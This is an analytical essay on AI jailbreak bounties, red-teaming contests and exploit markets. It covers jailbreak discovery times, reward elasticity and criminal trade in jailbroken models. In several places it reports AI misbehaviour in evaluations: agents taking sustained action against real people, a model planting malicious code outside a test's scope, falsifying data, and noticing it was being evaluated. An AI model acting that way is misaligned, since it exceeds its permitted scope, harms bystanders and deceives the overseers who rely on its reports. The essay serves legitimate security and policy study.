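| A leading model from 2024 or 2025 | Biology | 10 minutes, using a publicly known weakness |
| A leading model released six months later | Biology | More than 7 hours, using a new attack |
| GPT-5.5 | Cybersecurity | 6 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | Often a matter of hours, in every round of testing |

These times are not fully comparable. Jailbreaks for biology are usually harder to find, because developers have worked hardest on that subject. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, reports that one model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. AISI's testers also had help with GPT-5.6 that an attacker would lack. They could read OpenAI's exact policy and the reasoning of the system that checks the model's answers, and see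 immediately how the filters had classified each attempt.

Astra resisted jailbreaks better in some tests. Four private red-teaming firms looked for jailbreaks that would unlock forbidden behavior while leaving the model's abilities intact, and found none that met OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in the company's cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI's own testers, who could see Astra's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help with exploits.

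OpenAI does not expect to find every flaw. Its system card for Astra calls jailbreaks "an endemic issue for AI models" and says that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model based on deep learning, the method behind all current frontier models. OpenAI says it aims to make attackers spend considerable time and effort finding one.

### Are the jailbreaks running out?

The time needed to find a first jailbreak rose from ten minutes to seven hours between two models, the later of which had stronger safeguards. This does not show that the number of flaws is limited, because a new filter can block the easy attacks and leave an unlimited number of hard ones. AISI attributes the differences between models mainly to how much effort developers put into their defenses, and found almost no correlation between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack.

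A better test would keep one model unchanged and measure the time to find the second, tenth and fiftieth jailbreak. If jailbreaks were running out, each would take longer to find than the last. The closest example is the repeated testing of GPT-5.6, in which AISI reported jailbreaks, OpenAI improved the safeguards, and AISI tried again. AISI found universal jailbreaks in every round and expected further testing to find similar ones. A very large supply of jailbreaks would produce this pattern, but OpenAI was changing the safeguards throughout and did not publish the time for each round.

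The four firms' failure to break Astra is some evidence that flaws are scarce, at least for outsiders, but it is weaker evidence about attackers with better methods. In February 2026 AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so automation may soon produce in a few minutes a jailbreak that takes all day to find by hand.

The skeptics are therefore probably right that developers can't fix every jailbreak, but developers can still benefit from searching. If a developer's repairs raise the price of the next jailbreak from $58 to $14,000, many would-be attackers will give up, even if there are as many jailbreaks left as before. AISI also points out that strong safeguards on the leading models give governments and companies time to prepare for abilities that will later become cheap and widely available.

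Rescorla's model also treats each flaw as separate from the others, so fixing one never makes the rest harder to find. An AI developer can sometimes use one discovery against many attacks, as OpenAI does when it trains its models on attacks found by GPT-Red. Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of computing time on specialized chips to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. The best one worked on 10% of a set of cybersecurity tasks, and on none after OpenAI changed its safeguards. But OpenAI already knew about that attack, and AISI was still finding others, so the changes did not protect against every attack.

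### Reports that nobody has time to check

The skeptics also complain that organizations can't keep up with the reports they already receive. A flood of AI-generated reports led GitHub to split its bounty in July 2026, and Google froze its bounty for open-source software after a similar flood. Both cases concern ordinary software, where an AI tool can produce a convincing description of a bug that doesn't exist.

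Suppose a reviewer can check 40 reports a week. If 40 arrive and four are genuine, the reviewer confirms all four. Suppose AI tools then triple the number of false reports. The reviewer now receives 112 reports, of which four are still genuine, and checking them in random order confirms between one and two genuine reports a week. Researchers are finding as many flaws as before, but the company learns of only about a third of them. Raising the bounty could make matters worse if it attracted more false reports than good ones. Extra money would be better spent on a second reviewer, or on software that discards false reports.

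Jailbreak reports may be easier to handle than reports of misalignment, because developers can automate much of the checking. OpenAI first tests each cybersecurity jailbreak from its private testers on a small set of exploit tasks, then runs the full benchmark to see how much of its ability the model retains when jailbroken.

Developers may also have no good fix for a flaw once it is found. Moussouris argued that blocking the Fable 5 bypass would hurt defenders. Zvi Mowshowitz, commenting on the system card in *GPT-5.6*, argues more generally that defensive and offensive cybersecurity work overlap. More reports of such a bypass would not help a developer block it.

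Finding flaws and repairing them are harder to separate than the skeptics suggest. After AISI jailbroke GPT-5.5, OpenAI updated its safeguards several times, but AISI couldn't verify how well the final version worked. Checking it would have meant trying to break the model again. Funding for repairs therefore has to cover some searching too, to test whether the repairs work.

Finding more flaws can also help a team that can't fix them all. A team that can repair ten flaws a month and knows of only ten will repair those ten, however trivial, but if it knows of 50, it can start with the worst. This works only if someone has checked the reports well enough to rank them, so a long list is most useful to a developer that has already hired enough reviewers.

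### Findings that matter without a repair

Rescorla's argument is about numerous flaws that can be patched. Dangerous capabilities are different because each one raises a single question, such as whether a model can carry out a certain kind of cyberattack, and the answer can determine who gets to use the model. An attacker's chance of finding some other flaw doesn't change that answer.

OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6 depended partly on whether GPT-5.6 Sol reached the "Critical" threshold in the company's safety policy. A model reaches it if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI had GPT-5.6 Sol spend days looking for exploitable flaws in widely used software, including browsers. The model found promising leads but never produced a complete working attack, so OpenAI judged that it was below the threshold and made it broadly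 available with safeguards. The result gave OpenAI nothing to repair in GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI needed it to make the release decision. OpenAI was more worried about Astra's cybersecurity abilities, and it introduced that model's advanced defensive features in phases, starting with a limited set of organizations.

Findings about misalignment can also change what people do before anyone knows how to retrain the model. In August 2026 AISI reported that AI agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had gone well beyond their task and taken sustained action against real people. AISI paused its riskiest tests. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), AISI then tightened the agents' internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran, and reconsidered how it designs them. It resumed most testing around the end of September.

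AISI also tested Astra for similar behavior before its release. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (AISI, 2026) reports that the model, when given a difficult cybersecurity challenge, sometimes tried to plant malicious code in software outside the scope of the test. It did so more often than earlier OpenAI models. This happened in 60 of 499 simulated runs when the instructions didn't mention whether internet access was in bounds, and in two of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Anyone running such a test can make the instructions more explicit without retraining the model. The simulations may not match Astra's real conduct, because AISI had switched off its cybersecurity filters and the model often suspected that its surroundings were fake.

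A skeptic could reply that developers often learn of a problem and release the model anyway. OpenAI found that Astra's written reasoning revealed less about its misbehavior than earlier models' reasoning, which makes Astra harder to monitor. It still released the model because other tests suggested that it was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to respect security restrictions. But OpenAI also extended its monitoring for misalignment to outside users' work with Astra, and committed not to accept further declines in what its models' reasoning reveals beyond some limit without new evidence that the models are aligned. The limit is not public, so outsiders can't tell how much the finding will constrain OpenAI's next release.

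There is also good evidence that too little searching is done for misalignment. Apollo Research had three days to test Astra, and could see its reasoning on only two of them. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs. A test of 100 runs, the number reported for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same task, would have had about a 16% chance of catching this. Astra's reasoning also often mentioned that it was under evaluation. Apollo concluded that, given this evaluation awareness and the short testing period, the low rates of misbehavior it found were not substantial evidence about whether Astra was aligned.

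## Do larger rewards bring more discoveries?

Paying more for discoveries helps only if people respond by searching longer, harder or in better places. Economists measure that response with the elasticity of supply, the percentage change in what people supply divided by the percentage change in price. If a company doubles its bounty and receives 20% more reports, the elasticity is 20/100, or 0.2. When the elasticity is above 1, reports grow faster than rewards.

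The best estimates come from ordinary software, where bounties have a longer history. Even there, the effect of a higher reward is hard to isolate, because companies often raise rewards when reports dry up, which can make it look as if higher rewards reduce reports. In 2012 Google raised its rewards for Chromium, the open-source project behind the Chrome browser, after a "significant drop-off" in outside reports (Chromium Blog, *Chromium Vulnerability Rewards Program*, 2012). Two years later it tripled the usual maximum, from $5,000 to $15,000, because Chrome's flaws had become even harder to find, according to the Chromium Blog (2014).

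### Google's increase in 2024

In July 2024 Google raised the rewards in its main bounty program, which had barely changed since 2013. The maximum went from $31,337 to $101,010, while rewards for the least important products stayed about the same. Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025), in *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, compared the 18 months before the increase with the six months after it. Most of them worked at Google and could use its internal records. They counted only distinct flaws that Google's reviewers had classified as vulnerabilities, and left out any that came from special grants or events. This left 957 vulnerabilities from 487 people.

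| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities a month | 35.4 | 48.3 | +37% |
| Average payment for each | $1,507 | $4,175 | +177% |
| Top-tier vulnerabilities a month | 0.33 | 3.33 | +900% |
| High-merit vulnerabilities a month | 1.5 | 5.7 | +278% |

The overall elasticity is 37/177, or about 0.21, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.09 to 0.45. Google's payments rose from about $53,000 to $202,000 a month, so each additional vulnerability cost it roughly $11,500, compared with the old average of $1,507. But the larger rewards also brought in better vulnerabilities. Google received 20 in the top tier, which covers its most sensitive products and flaws with global impact, in the six months after the increase, compared with only six in the 18 months before.

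The response was also much stronger for "high-merit" reports, which reviewers had marked as exceptional. Wang and colleagues estimated an elasticity of 1.34 for these reports. In an earlier version of the paper, their estimate was 2.16, with a confidence interval from 0.70 to 9.00, so we can be more confident that the response was strong than about its exact size.

The higher rewards may not have caused all of this. When Wang and colleagues tested for a sudden jump in July 2024, they estimated 13 extra vulnerabilities a month, with a confidence interval from −2.5 to 28.6. The effect may have been gradual, though, since a vulnerability can take months to find. More seriously, the overall increase disappeared when they excluded flaws in Google's cloud products, which were about 40% of the total. Google launched a separate cloud bounty in October 2024, and the publicity alone may have attracted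 reports. That December, it also gave a large grant to some of its top researchers, which drew them away from the rest of the program. But the increases in top-tier and high-merit vulnerabilities remained when the cloud products were excluded.

The way Google classified reports could explain part of those increases. It redrew the categories in its reward table in July 2024, and its own reviewers decided which reports had high merit. The average payment is also an imperfect measure of price, because it rises when people send in better reports. In two other Google programs, the average payment rose 76% even though the posted rewards had not changed.

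People who had taken part before the increase found fewer vulnerabilities in total afterwards, but more high-value ones. The number of newcomers did not clearly rise, though a few were very productive. Wang and colleagues suggest that most participants are "incidental" researchers, who come across a flaw while using Google's products and will report it for any reasonable sum. A smaller group of professionals treats the work as a source of income and goes where the pay is best.

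Some of those professionals may have come from other companies' programs. If they would otherwise have been finding flaws elsewhere, Google still benefits, but society gains less than Google's figures suggest. AI developers' bounties could have the same effect. If OpenAI doubled its rewards and attracted people who had been testing Claude, OpenAI would receive more reports without anyone searching more.

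The total kept rising until at least September 2025, but top-tier and high-merit vulnerabilities tapered off later that year. Searchers may have already found the easier ones in late 2024. By the time of this decline, however, AI tools for finding bugs had spread, other companies had raised their own rewards, and Google had added AI products to one of its comparison programs, so the later figures are weak evidence about the effects of the 2024 increase.

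### Estimates from HackerOne

*Hacking for good* (Sridhar and Ng, 2021) studied many companies at once, using records from August 2014 to January 2020 from HackerOne, where Ng worked. The data contained more than 3,800 monthly observations of bounty programs, which had together received over 50,000 valid reports.

Sridhar and Ng's main estimate implies that doubling a program's average bounty brings about 0.55 more valid reports a month, an increase of about 14% for the median program, which received four. They put the elasticity at between 0.1 and 0.2, close to the overall figure from Google.

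The agreement is less reassuring than it looks because Sridhar and Ng used a weaker method. They had no measure of how severe the flaws were or how much software each program covered. Severe flaws earn more and are rarer, so a program that mainly receives severe ones could have high bounties and few reports even if money motivates people strongly. Sridhar and Ng think they probably underestimated the elasticity for this reason. They also didn't use statistical techniques to separate cause from effect for the size of the bounty, though they did for the arrival of new programs and the time companies take to resolve reports.

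Their model leaves most of the variation unexplained, even after allowing for fixed differences between programs. Some of the results also depend on the analysis. The article and Sridhar's thesis, also called *Hacking for Good*, found the same elasticity, but the thesis found that new programs took reports away from older ones, while the article found no significant effect.

HackerOne's program managers told Sridhar and Ng that newcomers care least about how much a bounty pays because they want experience and exposure, while the best hackers care more because they have other offers. That fits what happened at Google. It also fits the findings of *Summon a Demon and Bind it* (2023), a study of people who attack language models. Most participants said they did it for fun, and many mentioned curiosity or concern about harm. A small bounty for ordinary jailbreaks may therefore pay people for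 work they would have done anyway, though it could still persuade them to report what they find.

### Fixed payments and occasional large ones

*An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) found that over three years Chrome spent about $580,000 on 501 bounties and Firefox about $570,000 on 190, an average of roughly $1,160 and $3,000 each. Firefox paid a fixed amount per bounty, while Chrome usually paid little but sometimes a lot.

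Occasional large payments may get more out of the same budget, perhaps because people overvalue a small chance of a big prize, but a comparison of two programs for different browsers can't establish this. Firefox had far more critical vulnerabilities, which Finifter and colleagues attributed to its design. Chrome may also have had more flaws that were easy to find, or more people looking.

The study gives better evidence that bounties are good value for the company. Outsiders found 28% of the vulnerabilities that Chrome patched and listed in its security advisories, and 24% of Firefox's. Network Computing reports that the bounties cost $485 a day for Chrome and $658 for Firefox, compared with about $500 a day for one employee on a browser security team. Companies save money partly because they don't pay outsiders whose searches find nothing. The typical recipient in either program had earned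 only one reward.

*The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023), another study of these browsers, compared the flaws found by bounty hunters, the companies' own teams and attackers, and found significant differences between all three. So bounty hunters can find flaws that a company's staff would miss, but they may not find the ones that attackers use. Raising every reward by the same percentage would do little to change that. The study recommends giving hunters more incentive to look for the types of flaws that attackers are likely to exploit.

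### A race with attackers

A bounty can be worthwhile even if it doesn't increase the number of flaws eventually found. *Merchants of vulnerabilities* (Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang, 2024) models a race in which honest and malicious hackers look for the same severe flaw and only the first to find it gains anything. The software company chooses its release date and the bounties for severe and minor flaws. A higher bounty makes honest hackers try harder, which raises the chance that they find the severe flaw first.

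How much a larger bounty helps honest testers find a flaw before attackers do depends on the elasticity of their search effort. Suppose testers and attackers are equally likely to find a flaw on any given day, so the testers have a 50% chance of finding it first. The developer then doubles its bounty. If the elasticity is 0.2, the testers search 20% faster and their chance rises to 1.2/2.2, or 55%. If it is 1.34, as for Google's high-merit reports, their chance rises to 70%. Someone finds the flaw in every case, so the higher bounty changes only who finds it first.

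In Gal-Or and colleagues' model, a bounty raises the company's expected profit whenever the conditions for running one hold, because it replaces some of the risk of a costly attack with a limited payment for results. The company should invite fewer honest hackers to a private program than the attackers it expects. This fits a common finding that contest entrants try less hard when they have more rivals.

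The model also implies that a company with a bounty will release its product earlier, because flaws left in at launch are less dangerous to the company. Some of the benefit of a bounty may therefore be a faster release rather than a safer product. Gal-Or and colleagues limit this result to companies that can check reports and deliver fixes quickly. The model uses no data on actual bounties, and it considers only the company's gain, not everyone's.

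### Anthropic's bounties and public challenge

The evidence on AI is much thinner, partly because developers have changed their safeguards, rules and rewards at the same time. In August 2024 Anthropic invited experienced researchers to apply to test a safeguard it had not yet released, and offered up to $15,000 for a new universal jailbreak (*Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*). The safeguard was an early version of its "constitutional classifiers", filters that screen users' prompts and the model's answers. Anthropic later reported that 183 people had spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on it without finding a universal jailbreak.

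If universal jailbreaks turned up at random, at an average of one every 1,000 hours, the testers would have had only about a 5% chance of finding none in 3,000 hours. So they would probably have needed more than 1,000 hours on average to find one. At $100 an hour, that is over $100,000 of work for a prize of at most $15,000. The early version they tested refused too many harmless requests to be practical, which probably made it harder to break than a product would be.

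In February 2025 Anthropic opened an improved version to the public for about a week. By its account, 339 people spent an estimated 3,700 hours on the challenge. Four got through all eight levels, one with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid $55,000 in total. That comes to about $15 per hour of searching, though most participants earned nothing.

Finding one universal jailbreak in 3,700 hours is not clearly different from finding none in 3,000. Even if it were, the public challenge differed in its safeguard and participants as well as its prizes, so the difference in results could not be attributed to the prizes.

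Later rounds have the same problem. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* reports that Anthropic's maximum reward has more than doubled since 2024, but that its bounties also began covering fewer subjects and the May 2025 round lasted only about a week. The bounty for Fable 5 produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours. In these figures, discoveries did not increase as rewards rose, which is what one would expect if Anthropic raised rewards because its safeguards were getting harder to break.

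### Prize contests

Contests get more people to test more models. Gray Swan, a security company that tests models for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, runs Arena, a public platform where people compete to break AI systems. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company relaunched Arena on October 20, 2026, with its largest contest so far. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI put up $300,000 in prizes for prompt injections, and Gray Swan planned to release new scenarios each week until November 2.

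Two earlier Gray Swan contests give some idea of what such prizes buy. The one described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* offered $171,800 in prizes and drew 1.8 million attempts, more than 60,000 of which succeeded. The one that Dziemian and colleagues studied offered $40,000 and drew about 272,000 attempts. The first contest had about four times the prize money and drew almost seven times as many attempts, but the two used different models and tasks. Attempt counts can also overstate how productive a contest was, because thousands of attempts may be slight rewordings of the same idea.

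The supply of capable people may now limit these contests more than the prize money does. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that when Arena opened in September 2024, clever red-teamers could usually jailbreak even the best-protected chatbots within about a day. The top performer was a lawyer. Attacking an AI agent takes more technical skill, because the attacker has to set up the test environment and plant instructions where the agent will find them. Fredrikson said fewer people were able and willing to do this.

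Arena's online community has about 15,000 members, and Gray Swan has had to work to keep them interested. If the company divided the $300,000 equally among them, each would get $20, so most must be taking part for other reasons or hoping for a top prize. Gray Swan is also working on beginners' challenges, training certificates and a route into paid testing. If few people have the skills, training more people may eventually bring more discoveries than a larger prize would.

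### OpenAI's six safety rewards

OpenAI's bounties show that the advertised maximum can be a poor guide to what finders earn. OpenAI opened its security bounty in April 2023 and almost at once rewarded 14 findings, paying an average of $1,287.50. Most of the rewards were between $200 and $300, and one was $6,500 (Fortune, 2023). OpenAI raised the maximum fivefold in 2025, but in the spring of 2026 Quinn reported an average of $590.95 over the previous three months. By then OpenAI had rewarded more than 400 security findings.

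OpenAI has rewarded few safety findings. It announced its safety bounty on March 26, 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*. A few days later, Quinn found that two findings had earned an average of $500. In June, the forum post *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* put the total at six, with an average reward of $250 over the last three months. Since $250 is the program's minimum, every finding rewarded in those months must have earned that amount. If the two early findings were rewarded before then and the other four earned the minimum, OpenAI had paid $2,000 in all. The post also says that the program started in July 2025. If so, OpenAI took almost a year to reward six findings.

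The post's author thinks the most likely explanation is that OpenAI's systems are mostly robust, but the total is equally compatible with two others. One is that few people are looking. For someone who values her time at $100 an hour, a $250 finding justifies at most two and a half hours of work, including writing the report. The other is that OpenAI's rules on scope and proof exclude most of what people find.

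Every model in Dziemian and colleagues' contest failed at least some of the time, which is some evidence against robustness as a full explanation. But an attack can succeed in a contest without meeting OpenAI's standards for reliability and harm.

The right response depends on which explanation is correct. If flaws are scarce, a higher reward would mostly waste searchers' time. If searchers are scarce, it might work well. If the rules are too strict, OpenAI could get more useful reports by loosening them, without raising the reward. As with an unclaimed bounty, outsiders can't tell which explanation is right without knowing how much people searched and how many reports were rejected. Six rewards from ten reports would suggest a shortage of searchers, while six from 2,000 would suggest strict rules or many bad reports.

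### Paying for novelty

Companies that pay by volume tend to get more attacks, but not necessarily more varied ones. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), some crowdworkers, who earned more by completing more tasks, settled on a template for requesting an insulting term that began with a given letter and described a given group. They could then produce new attacks by changing the letter and the group. An obvious remedy is to pay more for attacks that differ from earlier ones.

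Rehse, Valet and Walter (2025), in *Testing Novelty Incentives in Human Red Teaming*, tried this in two preregistered experiments, with plans published in advance. They recruited 521 people for the first, in April 2025, and 554 for the second, in July. Participants had three chats with a small, older Mistral model and tried to make it produce harassing messages. They saw automatic scores after every reply and typically spent a little over half an hour on the whole task.

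One program scored each reply from 0 to 1 for harassment. Another scored its novelty by converting the text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measuring the distance to the most similar earlier reply. The control group earned a bonus in proportion to the harassment score alone. The other group's bonus also depended on novelty, which ran from 0 to 1 in the first experiment and from 1 to 2 in the second. A reply with a harassment score of 0.8 that was halfway up the novelty scale would earn the following shares of the basic bonus:

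| Group | Calculation | Share of the basic bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Control, both experiments | 0.8 | 80% |
| Paid for novelty, first experiment | 0.8 × 0.5 | 40% |
| Paid for novelty, second experiment | 0.8 × 1.5 | 120% |

In the first experiment, people paid for novelty could earn at most as much as the control group for the same harassment score, and in the second they could earn at least as much. Using both pay scales helped the researchers separate the effect of asking for novelty from the effect of paying more or less.

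Paying for novelty backfired in both experiments. The control group scored higher on the main measure, harassment multiplied by novelty. People who had to think about novelty were much worse at getting harassing replies, and their best replies were only slightly more novel. Higher pay did not make people work harder either. In the second experiment, those paid for novelty could earn up to twice as much as the control group, but they did not send significantly more messages.

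Paying for novelty looks better when failed attempts are excluded. Among replies that passed a minimum harassment score, those from people paid for novelty were consistently more novel, and at some thresholds they also did better on the combined measure. These participants' own messages were also a little more varied, although the model's replies as a whole were not. The results suggest paying a novelty bonus only for attacks that are harmful enough to matter. Rehse and colleagues also suggest letting people explore new subjects first and then try to elicit harm within them, because many struggled to do both at once.

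The evidence against novelty pay is not very strong. The researchers had planned to test whether it raised the combined score. When they tested whether it lowered the score, they got p-values of 0.025 and 0.037, but a test that allowed for an effect in either direction would roughly double these, to about 0.05 and 0.07. The paper is an unfinished draft that lacks several tables and elsewhere describes the two experiments as having "over 200 participants". The participants were amateurs who spent half an hour trying to get a small model to produce insults, which is very different from an expert spending weeks on a universal jailbreak.

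Other ways of paying may suit creative work better. *Incentivizing Creativity* (2016), a large laboratory experiment, found that tournaments substantially increased creative output, while a more generous upfront wage did not. It found no sign that prizes reduced people's enjoyment of the task. A developer could therefore give a monthly prize for the most original serious attack, chosen by judges who know the earlier attacks, instead of showing every participant a novelty score.

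### What extra money is likely to buy

The strongest case for larger rewards is that they improve the quality of reports. When Google raised its rewards, the number of top-quality reports grew far more in proportion than the total, and that finding held up when the overall increase did not. A developer that copied Google would raise its top rewards sharply and leave the small ones alone. It should expect only a modest rise in the number of valid reports, perhaps 10% to 20% if it doubled the average payment, and possibly none. The experiments give no reason to think that money alone will increase novelty, especially when the people being paid lack the skill to find serious flaws.

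It is harder to know whether larger rewards uncover flaws that would otherwise stay hidden or only bring discoveries forward. The drop in Google's most valuable reports in late 2025 fits either explanation, because people may have found in 2024 what they would otherwise have found a year later. For a frontier model, though, the difference may not matter much. If a developer replaces its model after six months, finding a jailbreak in the tenth month is too late to prevent harm. Finding it five months earlier protects users as much as finding a flaw that would otherwise have stayed hidden.

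All the software estimates also measure how people respond to rewards, mostly before AI tools could do much of the searching. People have limited time to spend on a bounty, but someone with a good automated attacker can use extra money to buy more computing time almost immediately. Larger rewards may therefore increase reports of AI flaws, both good and bad, more than they increased reports to Google in 2024.

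AI developers could test whether larger rewards bring more discoveries, but most of their programs are too small to show an effect. If OpenAI's safety bounty rewarded two findings a month, the same percentage increase in findings as Google's would raise its six-month total from 12 to about 16, which could easily happen by chance. A better test would pool several developers' bounties, raise the rewards for randomly chosen categories of flaw, and record how many people searched, how long they spent, and what they found.

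## Do criminals, brokers and governments outbid developers?

Someone who finds a flaw can report it to the developer or sell it to a buyer who plans to use it and needs it kept secret from the developer. Ordinary software has an established market for such flaws, with brokers, written contracts and public price lists. If AI models had one too, developers' rewards would have to compete with it.

### How the trade in exploits works

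An exploit is code that uses a software flaw to do something the software's maker did not intend, such as taking over a phone. A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the maker hasn't repaired and may not know about. Many people who find these flaws sell exploits through brokers, whose customers include governments and spyware companies. This trade is often called the gray market because much of it is legal, even though the buyers want the flaws to stay unrepaired. Criminals also buy exploits, mostly on underground forums.

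In *What Is a Bug Worth?*, Ellis (2026) distinguishes four things a buyer can pay for: the flaw itself, a component that turns the flaw into a useful ability, a complete chain of components that takes over a device, and access to a target's data. Bounty programs often pay for the flaw alone. Intelligence agencies want lasting access, so they also pay for maintenance when a software update breaks the chain.

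Because an update can suddenly make an exploit worthless, buyers pay in stages. Maor Shwartz, who founded a brokerage, said in 2019 that its buyers took about 14 days to check an exploit, then paid part of the price up front and the rest over three to six months. According to Ellis, the brokerage's commission was 17% from companies and 15% from governments. Buyers also pay for exclusivity, since an exploit that many people use is more likely to attract attention. In 2013 the spyware company Hacking Team paid a finder $45,000, in monthly installments, for an attack on Adobe Flash that he remained free to sell to others. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026), a compilation of leaked, official and reported figures, lists that sale.

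The best-documented recent sales came to light through the prosecution of Peter Williams, an executive at the US defense contractor Trenchant who stole at least eight hacking tools and sold them to Operation Zero, a Russian broker. Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced* reports that the first contract was for about $240,000 and one in December 2023 was for $2 million. The last, in June 2025, was for $500,000, with $300,000 up front and two later payments of $100,000 each. Under one contract, Williams also agreed to provide at least three months of support at $10,000 a month.

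Paying in stages can make a contract worth much less than its face value. Suppose the exploit in the $500,000 contract had a 50% chance of still working at the second payment and, if it did, a 50% chance of still working at the third. The contract would then be worth $375,000 on average. A finder who also owed a broker 15% would keep about $319,000, so a developer could match the offer by paying $320,000 promptly.

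Exclusivity is hard to enforce. Williams discovered that a South Korean broker was using code he had written and sold to Operation Zero, and the US government says Operation Zero resold some of the tools to at least one unauthorized user. Dealing with such buyers also carries legal risks. In February 2026 a judge sentenced Williams to more than seven years in prison, and the Treasury sanctioned Operation Zero and another broker, Advance Security Solutions.

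### Broker prices beside bounties

TrendAI's *Edge Under Siege* reproduces the broker prices below from Crowdfense, a company in the United Arab Emirates. The other figures are rewards from the makers, reported by Ellis and ForkLog, or prizes at Pwn2Own, a hacking contest that TrendAI runs.

| Target | Crowdfense's advertised price | Maker's reward or contest prize |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone, with no action by the victim | $5 million to $7 million | Up to $2 million from Apple |
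| Android phone, with no action by the victim | $5 million | $605,000, a record Google payment in 2022 |
| Chrome on a desktop computer | $1.5 million | $85,000 to $200,000 for a major browser, Pwn2Own 2024 |
| Home router | $50,000 | $3,000 to $25,000, Pwn2Own 2024 |

TrendAI puts the broker Crowdfense's prices for phone flaws at 20 to 40 times contest prizes. For iPhones, Crowdfense's prices are only 2.5 to 3.5 times Apple's maximum reward. TrendAI also has an interest in the comparison, because it runs a program that buys flaws and reports them to the makers.

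A price list shows what a broker says it might pay, which is weak evidence of what anyone has received. The compilation of historical prices ranks lists sixth out of eight kinds of evidence, below court records, leaked contracts and good journalism. Brokers advertise their highest prices to attract finders, and the final price depends on negotiation. Hacking Team bought one Windows exploit for $95,000 after the seller had asked for $150,000. Prices also differ between lists. Red Hot Cyber reports that Crowdfense offered up to $8 million for an attack on WhatsApp, while Advance Security Solutions offered up to $2 million. According to SecurityWeek, the chief executive of Operation Zero, which offered up to $20 million, told TechCrunch that rivals' lists were outdated and that they probably paid more than the listed prices.

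The Williams case offers some support for both sides. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* calculates that Operation Zero paid an average of about $162,000 for each tool, far below its $20 million headline offer. But that average counts only the $1.3 million in upfront payments that prosecutors documented. The contracts came to more than $4 million, or over $500,000 for each tool, and Zero Day notes that nobody has published how much Williams collected. The $20 million offer was also for complete attacks on phones, which these tools may not have been. According to court records, the $2 million contract was in line with a reward the broker had publicly advertised, so advertised prices are sometimes close to agreed ones.

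Criminal listings are even harder to interpret. The security company Kaspersky counted 547 offers to buy or sell exploits between January 2023 and September 2024. Exploits for running code on someone else's computer averaged $100,000, but scams were common, according to EngineerIT's *Half of dark web exploit listings target zero-day vulnerabilities*. Antipov (2026), in *Пока разработчики не знают, хакеры уже торгуются. Внутри рынка 0-day*, describes a later survey by the Russian company BI.ZONE, covering January to October 2026. Some sales closed in under six hours, and a third of the offers concerned Microsoft products. The survey did not independently confirm that the exploits worked.

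AI may also be making these prices out of date. *Introducing the Half-Day* (d'Antoine, 2026) describes a heated debate among exploit sellers about whether AI-found flaws are flooding the market. Ellis expects AI to make ordinary flaws much cheaper to find, while the best-protected targets still require experts.

Governments have long bought exploits. A leaked budget showed that the US National Security Agency set aside $25.1 million for covert purchases of software flaws in 2013, and the FBI reportedly paid $900,000 for a way into a single iPhone in 2016. Governments can also get flaws without bidding, as China does by requiring reports of newly discovered flaws to reach a ministry within 48 hours.

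### What people sell for AI models

Little evidence suggests that brokers buy jailbreaks. Crowdfense's list, as TrendAI reproduces it, covers phones, browsers, routers and business software but no AI models, and Antipov mentions no AI models among the products in BI.ZONE's survey. Private purchases by governments would not appear in either source.

Criminals do pay for AI, but mostly for the convenience of a finished service. The best early measurements come from Malla, a 2024 study in which Zilong Lin and colleagues at Indiana University examined 212 criminal services built on language models. They identified eight underlying models and 182 prompts for getting around safeguards. Some sellers jailbroke commercial models so that customers didn't have to learn how, while others used models that had no safeguards to begin with.

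Security companies have since described similar services. In 2025 Cato Networks found one that ran on xAI's Grok and another that ran on Mixtral, a model that anyone can download. The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI* reports that subscriptions typically cost €60 to €100 a month or about €550 a year, and private installations cost €5,000. These are asking prices, and Cato did not measure how many people paid them.

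Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) describes a market full of fraud and hype, in which many brands are short-lived names for the same public models. It puts the cheapest memberships at a few dozen dollars and professional systems in the thousands, but warns that prices change too quickly for these figures to be definitive. The report has screenshots and expert judgment but no count of sales. Its skepticism about the criminals' products is somewhat more credible because Rapid7 sells protection against cybercrime and has more to gain from making those products sound dangerous.

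Rapid7 also found people selling stolen accounts and access keys for legitimate AI services. A buyer can use the service at the victim's expense and hide behind the victim's identity. This trade doesn't depend on a flaw in the model, and it makes jailbreaks less valuable to criminals whose requests look innocent. For example, someone translating a fraudulent invoice may need only an account that isn't in his own name.

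Jailbreaks themselves are also traded. ZeroFox's *Flash Report* covers underground discussion around the release of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. One participant said that cheap jailbreak prompts were on sale, and another claimed to have jailbreaks for nearly every major model, including two earlier versions of Claude, but gave no prices. ZeroFox found no one offering jailbreaks of Fable 5 or Mythos 5 on Telegram. One person who claimed to have bypassed Fable 5's restrictions within a day shared the method openly, but ZeroFox did not say whether it worked.

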